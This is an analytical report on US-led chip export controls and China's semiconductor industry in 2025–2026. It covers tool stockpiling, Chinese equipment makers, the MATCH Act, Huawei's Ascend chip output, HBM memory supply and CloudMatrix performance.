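In September 2025, Xie and his co-authors explained that delays between US export rules and matching Dutch and Japanese ones encourage stockpiling. The US usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its tool controls because their governments have their own controls. But those governments often took six months to match a new US rule, and sometimes never did. In the meantime, Chinese factories could order years' worth of equipment from Japan while American companies could not sell to them. Neither country had matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted tool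 could also reach China through a third country.

The Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron drew more than 40% of its fiscal 2025 revenue from Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. A US congressional committee that favours tighter controls estimated that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, equal to 39% of the main suppliers' revenue, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*.

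Xie and his co-authors wrote that Huawei had bought over $9 billion of tools, some to equip its own factories and some to take apart and copy. They described SiCarrier, which had recently raised $2.8 billion, as a toolmaker that Huawei created to do the copying.

### China's own toolmakers

The largest Chinese toolmaker is Naura, which sells etching and deposition equipment. It rose from eighth in the world by sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). AMEC, an etching specialist, ranked 13th. In March 2026 it presented tools for logic chips at 5nm and below, TrendForce reported, though a product launch doesn't show how well a tool performs in a factory. Industry sources also told the Chinese press that TSMC's Nanjing plant had ordered 5nm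 etching tools from AMEC.

China is much further behind in lithography. SMEE, its best-known lithography company, ranked 20th, and its machines are for older processes than ASML's, according to TrendForce. SMIC was reportedly testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, in September 2025, but a machine in trials still needs much more work before it can be used for reliable production. Yole Group, a French market research firm, estimates that Chinese suppliers had less than 5% of the country's lithography market in 2025. They sold mainly to companies that package finished chips, a step that needs much coarser patterns than making the chips does.

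Estimates of the overall domestic share of chip equipment differ widely. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports a China Semiconductor Industry Association figure of 35% for 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and above the 30% target. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2% for the same year, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% for 2030.

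The two organisations may define the share differently. Counting machines would give a higher domestic share than counting money spent, because imported lithography machines are so expensive. The result also depends on whether the total includes packaging tools and foreign-owned factories in China. A different mix of tools is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the association's figures also seem higher for individual types of tool. It puts the domestic share of etching and deposition tools above 40%, while Yole says only that it is over 30%. Yole's lower figure is safer to use, because the association represents an industry with a target to meet.

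The share of Chinese-made equipment is likely to grow. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, cited reports that Beijing now approves factory expansions only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both US parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would close several of the gaps Xie and his co-authors had described. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill as introduced would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted. A draft of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), also seeks a policy of refusing licences to service equipment at listed factories.

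Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that the sponsors later narrowed the bill but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines. The restriction would stop ASML from selling the 1980i even to Chinese factories that make older chips. A countrywide rule also makes more sense now that SMIC's methods are spreading. Ahmad and Wagner reported that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, on government orders.

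US allies would have 150 days to match the American restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their companies' equipment. This would end the long delays between US, Dutch and Japanese rules, but it would also give Chinese buyers five months to place rush orders.

The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and by July senators had added it to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Support for chip controls grew in November after a spy scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson, who saw "a developing consensus" for limits on chip exports to China.

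MATCH was still not law in early December. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The Dutch government's main objection is that the US would decide what a Dutch company may export.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese toolmaking

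ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, objects instead that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML would lose money under the bill, but Yole's figures give his argument some support. They show that the domestic share of China's tool market nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025, when the US introduced most of its controls.

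Chinese companies have gained most in etching, deposition and polishing, where foreign suppliers kept selling a lot, and least in lithography, where the Netherlands and the US have restricted the best machines. This makes the controls look less important, though it does not prove Dassen wrong, because lithography machines are also the hardest to build. But Beijing's subsidies and its rule on domestic equipment would favour Chinese toolmakers even if foreign companies could sell freely. Fear of future controls is probably one reason for those policies, and relaxing the current rules would not remove that fear.

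Dassen's view is compatible with Xie and his co-authors' complaint that the controls leak. Leaky controls may combine the drawbacks of strict controls and no controls, because they give China a reason to develop its own tools and time to import foreign ones while it does so. Based on evidence from 2026, the case for stricter rules is strongest for immersion lithography, where Chinese factories have no proven domestic substitute. It is weaker for etching and deposition, where Naura and AMEC could take over many of the sales that foreign suppliers would lose.

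Even a complete ban on new immersion machines would leave SMIC with the ones it has, and how long those stayed useful would depend on servicing. If Chinese firms can now maintain the machines themselves, as Xie and his co-authors had expected, a ban on foreign servicing would come too late to do much damage.

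## Huawei's Ascend chips, their memory supply and the CloudMatrix 384

### The dies from TSMC

SMIC's low yields on large dies did little to hold back Huawei's AI chips before 2026, because Huawei had a stock of dies from TSMC. In April 2025, Xie and his co-authors wrote that Huawei had got around US sanctions by buying about $500 million of 7nm wafers through another company. These wafers yielded about 2.9 million dies. An Ascend 910B needs one compute die, and a 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, needs two. The authors thought the stock would make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which uses it up exactly:

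800,000 × 1 + 1,050,000 × 2 = 2,900,000

The price is believable too. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so at the 63% yield calculated earlier for TSMC, 2.9 million good dies would take about 58,000 wafers. The total price works out to roughly $8,700 per wafer, which is normal for 7nm.

Xie and his co-authors also wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", only twice what it had earned from the sale. This was premature, because press reports at the time described a fine of $1 billion or more as a possible result of a US investigation. They also treated the $500 million in revenue as profit, which must have been smaller.

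In September 2025, Xie and his co-authors estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the rest were 910Bs, shipments over the two years would have required about 2 million dies, fewer than TSMC alone had supplied. Huawei also used some SMIC dies, but its shipments up to 2025 are weak evidence of what SMIC could make.

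Their estimate for 2025 was far above the US government's. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department had told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year. Xie and his co-authors called that figure "significantly off the mark", and later counts support them. The market research firm IDC put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Kessler may have left out chips with TSMC dies, which would make his figure less wrong but less useful as a guide to how many chips China had.

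### The memory stockpile

Each 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM. Xie and his co-authors estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They attributed 11.4 million of these to direct sales by Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western makers of AI chips.

They thought Samsung had shipped 7 million stacks in December 2024, after the US announced its control on HBM but before the deadline for full compliance. That is enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than Huawei's Ascend output in 2025. The new rule did not yet forbid these sales, and the authors mainly blamed the US government for signalling the restriction months ahead. The 7 million figure is hard to check because they first give the period as one month, but then write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter".

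Xie and his co-authors also alleged that intermediaries kept sending Samsung's HBM to China in 2025 inside finished products, which the rule treats differently from memory sold on its own. Their published evidence was a jump in one distributor's revenue. By September they believed this trade had stopped after they exposed it, but they suspected other smuggling continued.

They expected Huawei to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but their totals suggest that some should have been left. Even at eight stacks per chip, the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 would have used 10.5 million stacks, leaving 2.5 million. If a 910B takes only four, about 5 million would have been left. Packaging losses and other Chinese chip companies may account for some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining stockpile, together with HBM smuggled in 2025, could support another 430,000 910Cs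 in 2026, which would take 3.4 million stacks.

### The forecast for 2026 and the verdict on export controls

Xie and his co-authors expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million if it had unlimited memory. They concluded that export controls "have been effective in constraining and limiting Chinese chip production capabilities" and that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

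The best evidence for a memory shortage came from China's requests in trade talks, since a government would normally ask for whatever it needs most. Chinese officials had asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but according to SemiAnalysis they had not asked for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

The comparison with 5 million chips exaggerates what the HBM control achieved. Five million 910Cs would need 40 million stacks, three times what China had stockpiled, and foreign suppliers might not have had that many to sell. They would also need 10 million good dies. At the 39% yield calculated earlier for SMIC, those dies would require about 27,000 wafers per month, nearly half of the advanced capacity the authors expected SMIC to have in 2026 and far more than the small share it had been using for Ascends.

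SemiAnalysis also wrote that 20,000 wafers per month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but that many wafers would yield only about 1.6 million dies even with no defects. SemiAnalysis probably meant millions per year.

### What happened in 2026

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That is about twice as many as Xie and his co-authors thought Chinese HBM could support in a full year. Estimates for all of 2026 are also well above 2025's total. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* implies at least 1.06 million for Huawei, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million.

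Epoch AI's breakdown by memory source explains most of the error:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to the forecast of 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI assumes that these chips carry 96 GB each, compared with 128 GB on a 910C, so the forecast may have been slightly too high. Xie and his co-authors were therefore about right on Chinese HBM, but they got the number of chips wrong because Huawei designed a chip that didn't need it.

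They had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale. Huawei divided the work between two chips. The 950PR processes users' prompts, which depends mostly on arithmetic, so it can work with half the 910C's memory speed. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers.

The type of memory in the 950PR is uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported without naming a source that Huawei was shipping its own HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to the memory in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM.

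Counting chips also overstates Huawei's growth, because a 950 does less arithmetic than a 910C. Epoch AI counts the 1.5 million chips of 2026 as equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. On the same basis, the 805,000 Ascends of 2025 are equivalent to roughly 580,000 H100s. The number of chips would rise by 86%, but their total computing power by only about half. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 total to be less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia ships that year.

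### Market share and volume

Huawei's share of China's AI chip market rose from about 20% in 2025 to 28% in the first half of 2026, but most of that gain came from Nvidia's decline. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China in those six months, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose by at most 270,000. If Nvidia's shipments had not fallen, Huawei's actual shipments would have given it a share of about 22%.

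The market as a whole hardly grew. IDC's figures imply total shipments of about 2 million chips in the first half of 2026, compared with 4 million in all of 2025. Chinese companies were mainly replacing Nvidia's chips rather than adding to them, and the Ascend 950 is weaker than Nvidia's chips.

Chinese suppliers together had 41% of the market in 2025. Their share had passed 50% by July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). In 2025, Xie and his co-authors reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

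### Why Chinese HBM is still scarce

Rising chip prices suggest that memory was still short in late 2026. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of around $20,000, which would give the 950DT as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000 it offers about half as much. The price of the 950PR also rose by about 30% during the year, TrendForce reported.

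Export controls are only part of the reason CXMT makes so little HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated that at the end of 2025 CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers per month for HBM. A worldwide memory shortage had made ordinary memory more profitable than HBM, which gave CXMT a strong commercial reason to put off HBM, whatever tools it could buy. Its operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. Wang, Xie and Patel expected government pressure to raise its HBM capacity to about 30,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

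CXMT also finds HBM hard to make. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cited Reuters' sources as saying that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation, was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of December, though The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it was already making small quantities. Xie and his co-authors had thought CXMT would probably manage HBM3E in 2026, which it has only just done.

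In September 2025, SemiAnalysis called for controls on the whole Chinese HBM industry, since CXMT can pass the stacking work to packaging firms such as JCET. New restrictions would take time to have much effect because CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, expecting to be put on the Entity List, though it was not. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. It thinks that by then the weakness of Huawei's processors will start to matter more than the shortage of memory.

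### The CloudMatrix 384

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can work on one model as a single machine. Twelve of its 16 racks hold 32 chips each, and the other four hold network switches. Nvidia's best comparable system in April 2025, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 chips in one rack.

Copper cables cannot carry such fast signals between distant racks, so Huawei uses optical fibre. The system needs 6,912 transceivers, or 18 for each Ascend, to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with a similar optical network in 2022 but never put it into production. Xie and his co-authors wrote that it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

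The CloudMatrix can perform 300 petaflops (300 thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second), compared with 180 for the NVL72. Each Ascend has less than a third of the computing power of one of Nvidia's chips, but Huawei uses more than five times as many. The system needs 4.1 times as much power, so each operation takes about 2.5 times as much:

4.1 ÷ (300 ÷ 180) = 2.46

Huawei's system compares better on memory, by the authors' figures:

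| Measure | CloudMatrix compared with NVL72 | Power per unit compared with NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Memory speed | 2.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times | 1.2 times |

Xie and his co-authors argued that this extra power matters little in China, which is short of silicon, not electricity. They pointed out that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. This is good evidence that China can run inefficient chips, though the electricity still costs money.

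But the CloudMatrix uses even more HBM and compute dies, which China lacks. Chips in both systems have eight HBM stacks each, so the CloudMatrix's 384 chips need 3,072 stacks, compared with 576 for the 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72. For the same computing power, Huawei needs about 3.2 times as many stacks and compute dies. China's cheap power lets it run such systems but doesn't help it build them. The 2 million stacks forecast for CXMT in 2026 would equip only about 650 CloudMatrix systems.

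### Measured performance

The April 2025 comparison used specifications, not tests. Two months later, engineers at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow published measurements in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 256 of the system's 384 chips, using 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers.

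Each Ascend chip processed 5,655 prompt tokens per second, compared with 6,288 in published results for the H100. Each generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with 2,172 for the H100 and between 1,850 and 2,325 for the H800. Xie and his co-authors' total of 300 petaflops is also consistent with Zuo and colleagues' efficiency figures, which imply about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each chip, or about 290 petaflops at 16 bits for the whole system.

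The results indicate that a 910C is roughly comparable to Nvidia's 2022 generation for this task. Zuo and colleagues did not compare the CloudMatrix with the NVL72, so the results don't show that it beats the NVL72. They took the Nvidia results from other people's tests, some of which served more users at once. The paper doesn't cover training or power use.

Its best evidence for Huawei's design is the speed of the network. DeepSeek-R1 divides its work among many specialised parts called experts, so the chips must constantly exchange and combine results. With 256 participants, combining results took 149 microseconds on the CloudMatrix and 360 on H800s. The H800s were in small groups, with slower links between groups. The NVL72 connects 72 chips directly, so Huawei's advantage over it would probably be smaller.

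Huawei also had to serve fewer users at once to give each one faster replies. Lowering the limit on the gap between tokens from 50 milliseconds to 15 cut each chip's output from 1,943 tokens per second to 538.

### The systems that followed

Nvidia has since moved on to Blackwell Ultra and then Rubin, which it says delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the generation in the GB200 NVL72.

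Huawei's successor to the CloudMatrix 384 is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which was on display in Shanghai in July 2026. Its Ascend 950 chips each perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a third fewer than a 910C, though they can also use a faster 4-bit format. Huawei shrank each compute die from about 665 mm² to 400 mm², probably to get more working dies from SMIC, according to Epoch AI. At the defect rate used earlier for SMIC, this would raise the yield from 39% to 57%. Xie and his co-authors had forecast that by the end of 2025 SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production. SMIC may now make enough dies, but its yields still seem to affect how powerful Huawei can make each one.

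Huawei plans to launch the next chip, the 960DT, in early 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said in September 2026 that the company had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but he did not say how many chips each contained.
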